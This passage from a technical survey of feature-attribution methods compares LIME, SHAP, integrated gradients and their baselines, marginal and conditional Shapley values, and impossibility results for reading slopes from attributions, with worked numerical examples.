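| Shapley values with zeros | 10.3 | 0.47 |
| Shapley values with the surrogate | 4.4 | 3.15 |

Each explanation wins the test that shares its removal rule. A researcher could therefore make either one look better by choosing the test.

Separating the choices also makes it easy to invent methods. Across three datasets, Covert and colleagues tested 80 combinations, 68 of them new.

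### Fitting a simple model near the input

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, build on LIME's original idea and describe eight methods as local function approximation. The explanation is the simple model $g^*$ that best matches $f$ on random perturbations of the input:

$$g^*=\arg\min_{g\in\mathcal G}\ \mathbb E_{\xi\sim\mathcal Z}\,\ell(f,g,x,\xi).$$

Here $\mathcal G$ is a class of simple models, which for all eight methods is the class of linear functions. The random perturbation $\xi$ has the distribution $\mathcal Z$, called the neighbourhood, and $\ell$ is the loss. Han and colleagues require the expected loss to be zero exactly when $f$ and $g$ agree on every perturbed input. Their two losses are squared error, which compares the outputs of $f$ and $g$, and gradient matching, which is the squared distance between their gradients. Gradient matching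 is also zero when $f$ and $g$ differ by a constant, and Han and colleagues allow this exception.

With a baseline of zero, multiplying $x$ by a mask switches features off, and the methods have these settings:

| Method | Perturbed input | Distribution of $\xi$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | $x$ times a mask $\xi$ | Masks in proportion to LIME's weights | Squared error |
| Kernel SHAP | $x$ times a mask $\xi$ | Masks in proportion to the Shapley kernel | Squared error |
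| C-LIME | $x+\xi$ | Normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ | Squared error |
| SmoothGrad | $x+\xi$ | Normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ | Gradient matching |
| IG | $\xi x$ | Uniform between 0 and 1 | Gradient matching |

Kernel SHAP's infinite weights on the full and empty masks can't be probabilities, so those two masks must again be exact constraints. The remaining three methods are occlusion, the plain gradient (SmoothGrad as the noise goes to zero) and gradient times input (IG with $\xi$ restricted to values close to 1).

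For SmoothGrad and IG, describing the method as a best fit only restates its definition. The fixed vector with the smallest average squared distance to a random vector is that random vector's mean. SmoothGrad is the mean of many gradients, so it is the best fit to them. Any average, including the Shapley value, can be written as a fitting problem in the same way.

The table's entry for IG also has a technical problem, because $\xi$ is a single number that scales the whole input. Gradient matching then compares only the rate of change along the line, which determines the sum of the coefficients but not each coefficient. In their proof, Han and colleagues use a separate $\xi_i for each feature. If these are independent, the fit averages slopes over the whole box rather than along the line. For $x_1x_2^2$ at $(1,1)$ this gives $(1/3,1/2)$, whereas IG gives $(1/3,2/3)$.

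To obtain IG, one must take a separate slope for each feature but keep all the $\xi_i$ equal, and the loss then violates the framework's requirement. For example, the function $x_1-x_2$ equals the zero function everywhere on the line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, but their gradients differ, so the loss is 2 instead of 0. IG depends on how the model behaves just off the line, which the outputs on the line don't determine.

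### The no-free-lunch theorem

A linear function that matches a curved model in one place will usually be wrong somewhere else. Han and colleagues turn this into a theorem. Let

$$d(f,\mathcal G)=\min_{g\in\mathcal G}\ \max_{u}\ \ell(f,g,u)$$

be the smallest worst-case loss that any simple model can achieve, where $u$ runs over all possible inputs and $\ell(f,g,u)$ is the loss at $u$. Suppose an explanation $g^*$ has a loss of at most $\epsilon$ throughout a neighbourhood $\mathcal Z_1$ of $x$. Then there is another neighbourhood $\mathcal Z_2$ of $x$ in which the maximum loss of $g^*$ is at least $d(f,\mathcal G)$.

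The proof takes three steps:

1. Find the input $u^*$ where $g^*$ has its largest loss.
2. Let $\mathcal Z_2$ be the uniform distribution on the straight line from $x$ to $u^*$. The maximum loss on this line is the loss at $u^*$.
3. That loss is the worst case for $g^*$, so it can't be smaller than the worst case for the best simple model, which is $d(f,\mathcal G)$.

For example, take $f(x)=x^2$ on the interval from 0 to 1, with all straight lines as the simple models. The best line is $x-1/8$, which is off by 1/8 at its worst points, so $d(f,\mathcal G)=1/64$ for squared error. The tangent at $x=0.2$ is very accurate near that point, but at $x=1$ it is off by 0.64, a squared error of about 0.41.

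The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. The proof never uses $\epsilon$ or the method for finding $g^*$, so the result also applies to the best line, $x-1/8$. It doesn't compare two methods or show that each does better than the other in some neighbourhood. It also concerns the maximum loss, while the methods minimise the average, which can stay small if the line fits badly only over a short stretch. Han and colleagues conclude that looking for the best explanation is futile until the user specifies a neighbourhood. This is sound advice, but it already follows from the definition of $g^*$, which depends on $\mathcal Z$.

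### Choosing a method by model recovery

Han and colleagues propose a rule for choosing a method: if $f$ already belongs to the class of simple models, the explanation should be $f$ itself. For a linear model, this means that the attributions should be the model's coefficients. Their recommendations depend on the type of data:

- For continuous features, use C-LIME, SmoothGrad or the plain gradient. IG also passes if the user leaves out the multiplication by the input.
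- For binary features, use LIME, Kernel SHAP or occlusion.
- For other discrete features, design a new method, because none of the eight is suitable.

Among the methods that pass, the user should pick the one whose neighbourhood suits the application.

For continuous data, this rule favors slopes over contributions. In the earlier investment example, the slopes satisfy it, but the contributions that LIME with masks, Kernel SHAP and IG return do not. The rule is therefore unsuitable for finding out where the money came from. Removing the multiplication from IG makes it satisfy this rule but violate the sum rule.

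Han and colleagues give another reason to avoid masks on continuous data. If the model is $\sin(wx)$ and $wx=\pi$ at the input, the output is zero whether the feature is on or off, so no masking method can recover $w$. This is a limitation if the goal is to reconstruct the model. However, zero is the feature's correct contribution relative to a baseline of zero, and IG also gives zero.

Their experiments support the distinction between slopes and contributions. They trained a neural network to predict life expectancy from 20 features of a country and explained 100 of its predictions. They then changed the features that each method ranked lowest, which should have little effect on the prediction if the ranking is good. LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion, IG and gradient times input did best when these features were replaced with zero. SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best when random noise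 was added. Like Covert and colleagues' experiment with digits, this result shows that a test favours methods that perturb the input the way the test does.

When an explanation $g$ is treated as a fitted model, it also makes sense to hold back some of the perturbed inputs and measure the error of $g$ on them. Han and colleagues know of no LIME software that does this, so LIME explanations may overfit a small sample.

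### A taxonomy with five choices

Sarpong and Commey describe attribution methods by five choices: the value function, the reference, the path, the perturbation distribution and the conservation rule. The conservation rule determines how methods such as DeepLIFT pass a total backwards through a network. These choices cover IG, which the removal framework does not, but they can't be combined freely. IG uses a path but LIME doesn't, and neither uses a conservation rule. The list therefore can't be used to generate new methods in the way that Covert and colleagues' three choices can.

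The taxonomy's numbered results come from earlier papers, so it contains no new theorems about the methods. One of these results is Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness theorem, which is false as stated because it omits the symmetry axiom. Sarpong and Commey repeat the theorem with the same omission, so their version is also false.

It is mainly useful for reporting. Sarpong and Commey argue that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and offer a ten-item checklist for stating them. For the model $x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$, IG gives $(1/2,1/2)$ with the baseline $(0,0)$ and $(0,1)$ with the baseline $(1,0)$. A reader who sees only the attributions can't tell whether two studies' attributions differ because of their findings about the model or only because of their baselines.

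### GRALIS

Fanale's GRALIS has two parts, a general formula for existing methods and a new method that combines them. The general formula is

$$\phi_i=\int w(q)\,\Delta_i(q)\,d\mu(q),$$

a weighted average of effects $\Delta_i$ over some index $q$. For IG, $q$ is the position on the line and $\Delta_i$ is the slope times the change in the feature. For the Shapley value, $q$ is a set of features and $\Delta_i$ is a marginal contribution. Fanale uses the Riesz representation theorem, a standard result about continuous linear functions, to argue that every linear and continuous attribution must have this form. But the index and the effects can differ between methods, and the index can even differ between features. Two methods that share the formula may therefore have little else in common, and for IG and the Shapley value it only repeats the definitions.

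For every set $S$ of other features, the new method moves feature $i$ and the features in $S$ together from baseline to input, keeps the rest at the baseline, and integrates the slope for feature $i$ along this path. It then averages the results, weighting each by its Shapley weight times a second weight that is largest for sets that keep the input close to the baseline.

For $x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$ with a zero baseline, this combination attributes 1/4 to each feature, even if the further weight is constant. When $S$ is empty, $x_2$ stays at 0, so the slope for $x_1$ is 0. When $S$ contains $x_2$, the slope for $x_1$ rises from 0 to 1 and averages 1/2. The mean of 0 and 1/2 is 1/4, and $x_2$ gets the same by symmetry. Baseline Shapley and IG both give $(1/2,1/2)$, so the combination can differ from both methods even when they give the same result.

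Fanale proves the general version of this shortfall. With a constant further weight, a product of $d$ different features contributes only $1/d$ of its value to the total. The theorem is new and its formula is exact, but it describes a defect of the new method and doesn't connect the older methods.

Fanale also rejects two claims that would have connected the methods, namely that GRALIS becomes Kernel SHAP when the further weight is very wide and LIME when it is very narrow. In his example, the wide version's attributions add up to 8.5, while Kernel SHAP's would add up to 11. The narrow version keeps only the empty set, so it returns the effect of adding each feature alone to the baseline. Covert and colleagues had already obtained this summary from LIME's regression, as one of four.

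### Attributions as weighted sums of outputs

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, apply a related theorem directly to the model's outputs. They assume that the attribution is linear in the model and continuous, meaning that if a sequence of models approaches $f$ uniformly, their attributions approach those of $f$. For continuous models on the box $[0,1]^n$, every such method can be written as

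$$\phi_i(x,f)=\int f(u)\,d\mu_{i,x}(u),$$

where $\mu_{i,x}$ assigns positive and negative weights to parts of the input space. Choosing a method then means choosing these weights. The three examples in their table are averages of the output with feature $i$ fixed, and none of them is IG, LIME or the Shapley value.

Baseline Shapley nevertheless has this form. With two features, the weights for $x_1$ are $+1/2$ at the two corners where $x_1$ has its input value and $-1/2$ at the two corners where it has its baseline value. LIME with masks also has this form if the user doesn't cap the number of features, because its coefficients are then weighted sums of the outputs on the masks.

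IG does not have this form because it isn't continuous in the required sense. Consider the models

$$f_m(x_1,x_2)=\frac1m\sin\big(m^2(x_1-x_2)\big).$$

Their outputs never exceed $1/m$ in size, so they approach zero everywhere as $m$ grows. But on the line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ the slope for $x_1$ is always $m$, so IG gives $(m,-m)$, which grows without limit. So two models with almost identical outputs can have very different IG attributions, although their Baseline Shapley attributions must be close.

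Taimeskhanov and Garreau also prove that every method that satisfies the sum rule, the dummy rule, linearity and a stronger form of continuity gives each feature roughly the slope times the change in the feature. The error is at most $L_x nM/2$, where $M$ measures the model's maximum curvature and $L_x$ measures how sensitive the attribution is to changes in the model's outputs. They see this as generalising earlier findings about IG and DeepLIFT, but IG fails the continuity condition. The approximation still holds for IG by a simpler argument, because the average gradient on the line differs from the gradient at the input by at most $M/2$ times the length of the line.

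The general bound can be very loose. For Baseline Shapley on $x_1x_2^2$ at $(1,1)$, with a zero baseline and $L_x=2\sqrt2$, the bound is about 9, while the actual difference is about 1.6 and the model's output is 1. The theorem therefore gives little reason to expect similar attributions from all such methods on a strongly curved model.

Their framework also gives a formula for ReLU networks, which are linear within each of many regions. The attribution is the sum, over all regions, of the region's weight times the network's output at the region's centre of mass. The formula requires every weight to be positive or zero, which excludes every useful method that obeys the dummy rule. Under that rule, a constant model must have zero attributions because it uses no features, so the weights must sum to zero. If none are negative, they must all be zero. Taimeskhanov and Garreau give up such rules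 because they consider the usual axioms too restrictive, and they keep only linearity.

### How much an explanation narrows down the model

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) starts from what the user knows about the model instead of from the method's formula. The user knows that the model belongs to some class of functions, and seeing its prediction for one input rules out some of those functions. The framework measures how many more functions the explanation rules out. The paper finds that common explanations are uninformative if the user assumes little or nothing about the model, but become informative if the user can assume that it is simple or robust.

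Such assumptions affect what a user can learn from an explanation. The models $x_1x_2$ and $(x_1+x_2)/2$ both return 1 at $(1,1)$, and with a zero baseline IG and Baseline Shapley give $(1/2,1/2)$ for each. These attributions don't help a user tell the models apart, although their outputs at $(1,0)$ are 0 and 1/2. But if the user already knows that the model is linear, they can work out both coefficients from the same attributions and then the constant from the prediction.

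## What stands in for an absent feature

For the function $x_1x_2$ at the input $(1,1)$, IG's attributions are $(1/2,1/2)$ with a baseline of $(0,0)$ and $(0,1)$ with a baseline of $(1,0)$. On the line from $(1,0)$ to $(1,1)$, $x_1$ never changes, so it gets 0, and the slope in $x_2$ is 1 throughout, so $x_2$ gets 1.

Both results are correct. With the baseline $(0,0)$, both features change and share the rise in output. With $(1,0)$, only $x_2$ changes, so it gets the whole rise. Baseline Shapley gives the same numbers as IG in both cases because the model is linear in each feature separately. LIME with masks and no penalty also gives $(0,1)$ from the baseline $(1,0)$, since switching $x_1$ off changes nothing.

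All three methods depend on a choice of what stands in for an absent feature: the baseline in integrated gradients, the value function in Shapley values, and the replacement values or noise distribution in LIME.

### What a baseline assumes

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020), a study of image networks, links the choice of baseline to what it means for a feature to be missing. If the baseline is a black image, black pixels count as missing. Sarpong and Commey list other common choices, such as the mean of the data, a blurred image or a paraphrase of a sentence. Each removes different information. For example, pixels in a smooth area barely differ from their blurred versions, so a blurred baseline gives them almost no attribution.

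A baseline can also tailor the explanation to a decision. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest comparing a rejected loan applicant with a baseline that has the applicant's own values for features nobody can change, such as age. Age then gets an attribution of zero, and the whole difference in score goes to features the applicant could change. The drawback is that someone has to choose the baseline, and readers have to understand that choice.

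Some fields have several sensible baselines. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) considers weather and climate models, for which the baseline could be the average for that day of the year, a reference forecast or another simulation from the same ensemble. The choice determines what is explained, such as why today is unusual for the season or why two forecasts disagree. The paper also warns that the mean state of a system with many variables may never occur, in which case a model trained on real states has learned nothing about it.

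### Three value functions compared

Shapley values allow more choices, because $v(S)$ can be an average over many replacement values. The marginal expectation ignores the present features when it draws the absent ones, while the conditional expectation takes them into account:

$$ v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb E\big[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\big].$$

Take the model $x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$ again, with a dataset of four rows: $(0,0)$ twice, $(0,1)$ once and $(1,1)$ once. To find $v(\{1\})$, the marginal version sets $x_1=1$ and takes $x_2$ from each of the four rows, which gives outputs of 0, 0, 1 and 1 and an average of 1/2. The conditional version uses only the rows where $x_1=1$. There is one such row, $(1,1)$, so the average is 1. The complete results are:

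| Value function | $v(\varnothing)$ | $v(\{1\})$ | $v(\{2\})$ | $v(\{1,2\})$ | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single baseline $(0,0)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | (1/2, 1/2) |
| Marginal expectation | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 | (1/2, 1/4) |
| Conditional expectation | 1/4 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | (5/8, 1/8) |

The marginal and conditional versions divide the same total, 3/4, differently. In this dataset, $x_2$ is always 1 when $x_1=1$, so knowing that $x_1=1$ settles the prediction, and the conditional version gives $x_1$ more credit than the marginal version does. The marginal version also evaluates the model at $(1,0)$, which isn't in the data.

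If the features are independent, the present features carry no information about the absent ones, and the two versions are the same.

Marginal Shapley values are also called interventional or random-baseline, and conditional ones are also called observational or on-manifold. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) instead uses "interventional" for a third version, which accounts for real-world cause and effect. In that version, setting a person's income also changes their likely savings, but not their age.

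### What SHAP defines and what Kernel SHAP computes

Computing the conditional expectation in Lundberg and Lee's definition of SHAP values requires knowing how the absent features depend on the present ones, for every possible set. They therefore proposed two simplifications. The first is to assume that the features are independent, which turns the conditional expectation into the marginal one. The second is to assume that the model is also linear, so the user can replace each absent feature with its mean, a single baseline.

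Kernel SHAP normally assumes only that the absent features are independent of the present ones. It fills in the absent features from rows of the training data, whatever the values of the present features. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) therefore lists it as a method that defines one value function and computes another.

TreeSHAP, the SHAP library's algorithm for tree models, has two versions. One estimates conditional expectations from the share of training examples that reach each leaf, but in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) found that its results on a drug-use dataset roughly followed the marginal ones. The other version computes marginal values, and recent releases use it by default, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*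 (2026). So people who compute "SHAP values" today usually get marginal values, even though the 2017 paper defined them with conditional expectations.

### Credit for features the model ignores

The conditional version can break the dummy rule. Sundararajan and Najmi show this with the model $y^2$, which ignores its other input, $x$. Nearly all of their data is split equally between the points $(x,y)=(1,1)$ and $(1,2)$, where the model returns 1 and 4, so the average output is about 2.5. They explain the output of 25 at a very rare point, $(5,5)$, so the attributions must add up to about 22.5.

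No other point has $x=5$ or $y=5$, so either value alone identifies the input. Whichever feature comes first in the ordering raises the expected output from 2.5 to 25, and the other adds nothing. Each feature gets half of this 22.5 increase, even though the model never uses $x$.

They found the same problem in a model trained to predict the progression of diabetes from ten features, using data on 442 patients. The model is linear, and because of a lasso penalty it uses only body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement. The other seven features have no effect on any prediction. Baseline Shapley gave them zero attribution, but conditional expectations gave them nonzero attributions.

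Part of this comes from estimation rather than from the definition. Sundararajan and Najmi estimated conditional expectations from the rows of data that match the input on the present features. Exact matches are rare for continuous measurements. If every value of an input is unique, any one feature identifies the row, and all ten features get equal attributions. Adding tiny noise to the data is enough to cause this. Accepting approximate matches helps, but the attributions then depend on how close a match has to be. The diabetes example doesn't separate this effect from the effect of correlation between the features.

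Sundararajan and Najmi also report that conditional Shapley values violate linearity. In their example, $y$ gets the full 22.5 for the model $y^2$ and 0 for the model $x$, but 13.25 for the sum $y^2+x$. This happens only because they treat each separate model as having a single feature. If both features are counted as inputs to all three models, $y$ gets 11.25 for $y^2$ and 2 for $x$, which add up to 13.25. The example therefore shows that the attributions depend on which features are counted as inputs.

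### The case for being true to the model

Lundberg and Lee treated the marginal expectation as an approximation, but Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that it is the right quantity. Their example is much like the earlier one in which the model is $f=x_1$ and the two features are always equal. The conditional version then gives half the credit to $x_2$, even though the model doesn't use it.

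The argument distinguishes a person's real features from the numbers entered into the program. In the real world, income may affect savings, or a third factor may affect both. But whoever runs the program can change the income field and leave the savings field alone. The entries cause the output, so an attribution should measure their effects. In causal theory, one finds the effect of setting an entry by fixing its value and leaving the distribution of the other entries unchanged, which gives the marginal expectation. The argument doesn't require knowing how the real features affect one another.

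Janzing and colleagues also tested both versions on linear models with simulated data and smartphone sensor data. The marginal version came much closer to what they consider the correct attribution, $w_i(x_i-\mathbb E[X_i])$. But this formula is the marginal Shapley value of a linear model, so the marginal version had to match it, apart from sampling error. The causal argument supports their view better than the experiments do.

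### The case for being true to the data

*Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) takes the opposite view and extends Kernel SHAP to estimate conditional expectations. One method models the dependence between features with a normal distribution, and another gives more weight to training rows that resemble the input on the present features. In a simulation with ten skewed, correlated features, the best combination of these methods had an average error of 0.20, compared with 1.18 for both ordinary Kernel SHAP and TreeSHAP.

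These errors measure distance from the true conditional Shapley values. The simulation shows that users can estimate conditional values fairly well and that marginal values approximate them poorly, but it can't show which of the two a user should want.

The choice can reverse the sign of an attribution. Aas and colleagues trained a model to predict mortgage defaults from 28 features of customers' bank transactions, then added up the attributions within groups of related features. For one customer, the same group raised the predicted risk most under their method and lowered it most under ordinary Kernel SHAP.

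Frye and colleagues argue that two models should get the same explanation if they return the same outputs on all realistic inputs, because they behave identically in use. Conditional Shapley values guarantee this because they depend only on those outputs. Marginal Shapley values also depend on outputs for unrealistic inputs, which makes it possible to hide a model's dependence on a sensitive feature.

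They demonstrated this with a network that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. They trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network made the same predictions as the original for 98.5% of people, but the marginal attribution for sex, averaged over the dataset, dropped to zero. The conditional attributions were similar for both networks.

Janzing and colleagues would consider zero correct, because changing the entry for sex no longer changes the output. An auditor couldn't use that zero to find out whether predictions still differ between men and women. However, a nonzero conditional attribution doesn't prove that the model uses sex, or that anyone designed it to use substitutes for sex. Sundararajan and Najmi raise this objection, noting that a model that obeys a fairness rule against using a feature could still appear to break it.

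Frye and colleagues' experiment on outliers is harder to dismiss, because its correct answer doesn't come from either version of the Shapley value. They generated points with 20 features, each a noisy reading of the same hidden value, 0 or 1. In the 1% of points that were outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite value, so a good explanation should rank those five highest. A detector identified the outliers perfectly, but the marginal explanations failed for a quarter of the outliers when there was little noise, and for two thirds with the most noise. The conditional explanations failed far less often.

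The marginal version failed because it combines features from different points. If one point has a hidden value of 0 and the other a hidden value of 1, the mixture looks like an outlier even when both points are normal. The comparison inputs then already have high outlier scores, which obscures the effect of the five features.

### Choosing by purpose

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that neither version is right in general. They first show how correlation moves credit. Their model is $f=x_1+2x_2+3x_3$, the input is $(1,1,1)$, and the features are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The marginal Shapley values are $(1,2,3)$. If $x_2$ and $x_3$ have correlation $\rho$ and $x_1$ is independent of both, the conditional values work out to

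$$\Big(1,\;2+\frac{\rho}{2},\;3-\frac{\rho}{2}\Big).$$

As the correlation approaches 1, the two features become interchangeable as sources of information, and each gets 2.5.

Their example for the marginal version is a model of loan defaults. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value and set them to their means one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This result also followed from the setup, because the log odds in their model are linear, and setting a feature to its mean changes them by exactly its marginal Shapley value. But applicants want to know what would change this bank's decision, and the test does measure that.

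To examine the conditional version, Chen and colleagues used expression data on 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. A lasso model tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the others, including some that affect the response. Conditional values spread credit over the group and recovered more of the 40 genes. This is useful to a biologist who wants to know which genes affect the response, whether or not the model picked them. Chen and colleagues also found that elastic net, a regression method that keeps correlated features together, spreads the credit without conditional values, so a researcher can sometimes solve the problem by changing the model instead of the explanation.

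*Rational Shapley Values* makes a similar distinction, with marginal values for explaining the model and conditional values for explaining the system it describes. Users who know more about the system can decide which features get credit. In a linear model in *RelShap* (2026), one feature determines another. The method moves half of the derived feature's marginal attribution to the feature that determines it, but moves none from the determining feature to the derived one.

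The conditional version is difficult to use in practice because, with $n$ features, there are about $2^n$ conditional distributions to estimate. *shapr* (2025), an R and Python package that grew out of the work by Aas and colleagues, offers many ways to estimate them. But *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* notes that the package provides no confidence intervals with established guarantees.

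Kumar and colleagues point out another problem, which is that adding an exact copy of a feature changes the attributions of the others. Suppose the model is $x_Ax_B$, where the two features are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. At $(1,1)$, each has a conditional Shapley value of 3/8. If a copy of $x_B$ is added as a third feature, $x_A$ gets 5/12, while $x_B$ and its copy get 1/6 each, or 1/3 together. The attributions change even though the model and its predictions don't, so an analyst must decide which features to include. Kumar and colleagues conclude that both versions have serious problems, and doubt that Shapley values suit this purpose at all.

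### Inputs unlike any data

Unrealistic inputs aren't specific to the marginal version of the Shapley value. Kumar and colleagues describe a dataset in which the third feature is always the product of the other two. Suppose the input is $(2,2,4)$ and the baseline is $(0,0,0)$, both of which obey this rule. Each of the three methods still queries the model at points that break it:

- The edge walks of Baseline Shapley pass through corners such as $(2,2,0)$, where the third feature should be 4.
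- The straight line of IG passes through $(1,1,2)$, where the third feature should be 1.
- LIME's masks produce the same corners as the edge walks, and independent noise almost never preserves the product.

For images, Sundararajan and Najmi consider the straight line used by integrated gradients less unrealistic. From a black baseline, it passes through darker versions of the photograph, whereas Baseline Shapley mixes pixels of the photograph with black ones. Drawing the replacements from real data doesn't solve the problem. Frye and colleagues replace some pixels of a handwritten digit with pixels from other digits, and the result doesn't look like a digit. Training does little to constrain a model's outputs on such inputs, so explanations based on those outputs can be misleading.

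Conditional expectations can avoid these inputs, but only if the estimated distributions are accurate. IG has no conditional version of this kind, so researchers have changed its baseline or path instead.

### Recent work on baselines and paths

*FRInGe* (2026) reviews attempts to make IG less dependent on one arbitrary baseline. Some methods average over baselines drawn from the data. Another, Shapley Integrated Gradients, samples a set of baselines to approximate the feature sets in the Shapley formula. These methods still follow a straight line from each baseline to the input, so points along the line may be unrealistic even when the baseline is realistic.

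Other researchers bend the path to stay near the data. *Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2025) describes methods that treat realistic inputs as a curved surface within the space of all inputs and follow the shortest route along it. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) builds such a route from data points. It links each point to its neighbours, measures the length of each link using the model's gradients, finds the shortest chain of links from baseline to input, and adds up IG over the chain. If there is too little data, neighbouring points may be far apart, and the straight links between them can also stray from the data.

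The method in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) needs no extra data. It breaks down the difference between an image and its baseline using singular value decomposition, a standard way to write a matrix as a sum of simple patterns ordered by size. The path adds the largest patterns first, usually broad shapes, and fine texture and noise last. The paper reports cleaner attribution maps than earlier path methods produce.

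All of these paths run from baseline to input, so they keep the sum rule, but they can lose other properties of the straight line, such as symmetry. Suppose a 3-by-3 image is black except for a white block of four pixels in the top left corner and one white pixel in the bottom right corner. The model multiplies the top left pixel by the bottom right one, with white equal to 1 and black to 0. IG from a black baseline gives each of these two pixels 1/2, as the symmetry rule requires. The spectral path brings in the block first because it is the larger pattern, so with Kim and colleagues' usual setting, the top left pixel gets about 0.03 and the bottom right pixel about 0.97.

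Kim and colleagues prove a different kind of symmetry. If rotating an image by 90 degrees or reflecting it doesn't change a model's output, the attributions rotate or reflect with the image. They also prove that their order of patterns reconstructs the image as closely as possible at each level of complexity. They acknowledge that neither this order nor the straight line guarantees attributions that are faithful to the model.

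## What these attributions cannot tell a user

For a given baseline, Baseline Shapley and IG each produce attributions that sum exactly to the change in output from baseline to input. But users often have other questions. Exact attributions can mislead a rejected applicant who wants to know whether a higher income would help, and they give an engineer no information about why a prediction was wrong.

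### Same attribution, opposite slopes

Take a single feature with baseline 0 and input 1, and two models:

$$f_A(x)=x,\qquad f_B(x)=\min(1.5x,\;2-x).$$

With only one feature, the sum rule sets the attribution to $f(1)-f(0)$. The second model's output peaks at $x=0.8$ and is falling at the input, $x=1$.

| | $f_A$ | $f_B$ |
|---|---|---|
| Output at the baseline | 0 | 0 |
| Output at the input | 1 | 1 |
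| IG and Baseline Shapley | 1 | 1 |
| Slope at the input | 1 | −1 |
| Output if the feature rises to 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 |

A user who takes the positive attribution to mean that a higher value would raise the output is right about $f_A$ and wrong about $f_B$.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, by Blair Bilodeau and colleagues, extends this to any number of features. It treats the user's question as a hypothesis test. For example, the user may want to know whether the output rises or falls when feature $i$ increases slightly from its current value. The user sees the attributions but not the model, and answers "rises" or "falls", possibly with some randomness. Sensitivity is the probability of answering "rises" when the output rises, and specificity is the probability of answering "falls" when it falls. Each is a worst-case probability, calculated for the model on which the user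 is least likely to be right.

Someone who ignores the attributions and answers "rises" with probability $p$ has a sensitivity of $p$ and a specificity of $1-p$, which add to 1. By the theorem, no way of reading the attributions from IG, SHAP or any other complete and linear method can bring the sum above 1. The same limit applies to checking whether the model relies on a spurious feature near the input, and to advising people how to get a better outcome. This result concerns the model's behaviour right next to the input, unlike the no-free-lunch theorem, which concerns how badly an explanation fits elsewhere.

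### Why the attributions carry no information about the slope

The argument needs two assumptions. The class of possible models must be rich enough that a model's behaviour near $x$ doesn't restrict its behaviour further away, which is easily true of neural networks. The baseline must also lie outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about. The following version uses a single baseline:

1. Take any model $g$ with the desired behaviour near $x$, and let $a$ be its attribution for feature $i$. Choose any target number $c$.
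2. Build a function $h$ of feature $i$ alone that is zero near $x_i$ and equals $a-c$ at the baseline value $x'_i$.
3. The other features don't affect $h$, so they get zero. By the sum rule, feature $i$ gets $h(x_i)-h(x'_i)=c-a$.
4. By linearity, the attribution of feature $i$ for the model $g+h$ is $a+(c-a)=c$. Near $x$, this model is identical to $g$.

Any local behaviour can therefore occur with any attribution. Repeating the steps for every feature produces two models with the same full list of attributions, one rising and one falling at $x$. A user who sees only this list cannot tell the models apart, so if they answer "rises" with probability $p$, the sensitivity is at most $p$ and the specificity at most $1-p$.

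Step 3 also uses the dummy rule. Without it, a method could give $x_1$ its slope at the input and $x_2$ the rest of the total. That method obeys linearity and the sum rule, yet a user could read the exact slope of $x_1$ from its attribution. IG and the marginal version of SHAP obey all three rules, so this exception doesn't apply to them.

### Beyond the worst case

The theorem shows that misleading models exist, not that training usually produces them. But attributions can mislead even for an ordinary function such as $x^2$. If inputs and baselines are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the average output is 1/3. At $x=0.5$ the attribution is $0.25-0.33=-0.08$, although the slope is $+1$. The attribution and the slope have opposite signs on half of all inputs.

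Bilodeau and colleagues also tested the methods in experiments. They plotted ROC curves, which show the trade-off between sensitivity and specificity. Random guessing gives a diagonal line, and IG and SHAP often stayed close to it. The results support the theorem's practical relevance, but they are curves without summary scores, so they are less useful for measuring the size of the problem.

The theorem doesn't apply to plain gradients, SmoothGrad or the continuous variant of LIME, because they don't obey the sum rule. The gradient gives the correct slope for both models in the table, but it can mispredict the effect of larger changes. If the feature drops from 1 to 0.5, the output of $f_B$ drops to 0.75, although a slope of −1 implies a rise.

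SmoothGrad and C-LIME depend on the width of the noise. With a standard deviation of 0.1, both approach −0.94 for $f_B$, which is close to the true slope. With a standard deviation of 1, they approach $+0.05$, because about 42% of the noisy points fall on the steep rising side. LIME with masks doesn't distinguish the two models. A single feature has only two masks, so without a penalty its coefficient is 1 for both.

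### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users define the task precisely and then query the model. For example, two queries are enough to find out whether raising a feature from 1 to 1.1 increases the output.

It takes more computation to answer a question about a whole neighbourhood, such as at what share of nearby points an increase in the feature raises the output. A user can estimate this share by checking a random sample of those points. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, about 18,400 points are enough to estimate it to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, regardless of the number of features. This takes much more computation than a single gradient, but exact Shapley values for 20 features require about a million model evaluations.

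The remedy works only for users who know what they want to ask, and many people use attributions because they don't have a specific question.

### What changes for simpler models

The proof relies on models that can change direction abruptly between the baseline and the input. If the user can rule this out, attributions do give some information about slopes. If the slope of a one-feature model changes by at most $M$ per unit, the slope at the input is within $M|x-x'|/2$ of the average slope. In the example, the average slope and the distance are both 1, so the slope at the input must be positive if $M$ is below 2. The model $f_B$ has no such limit because its slope jumps at 0.8.

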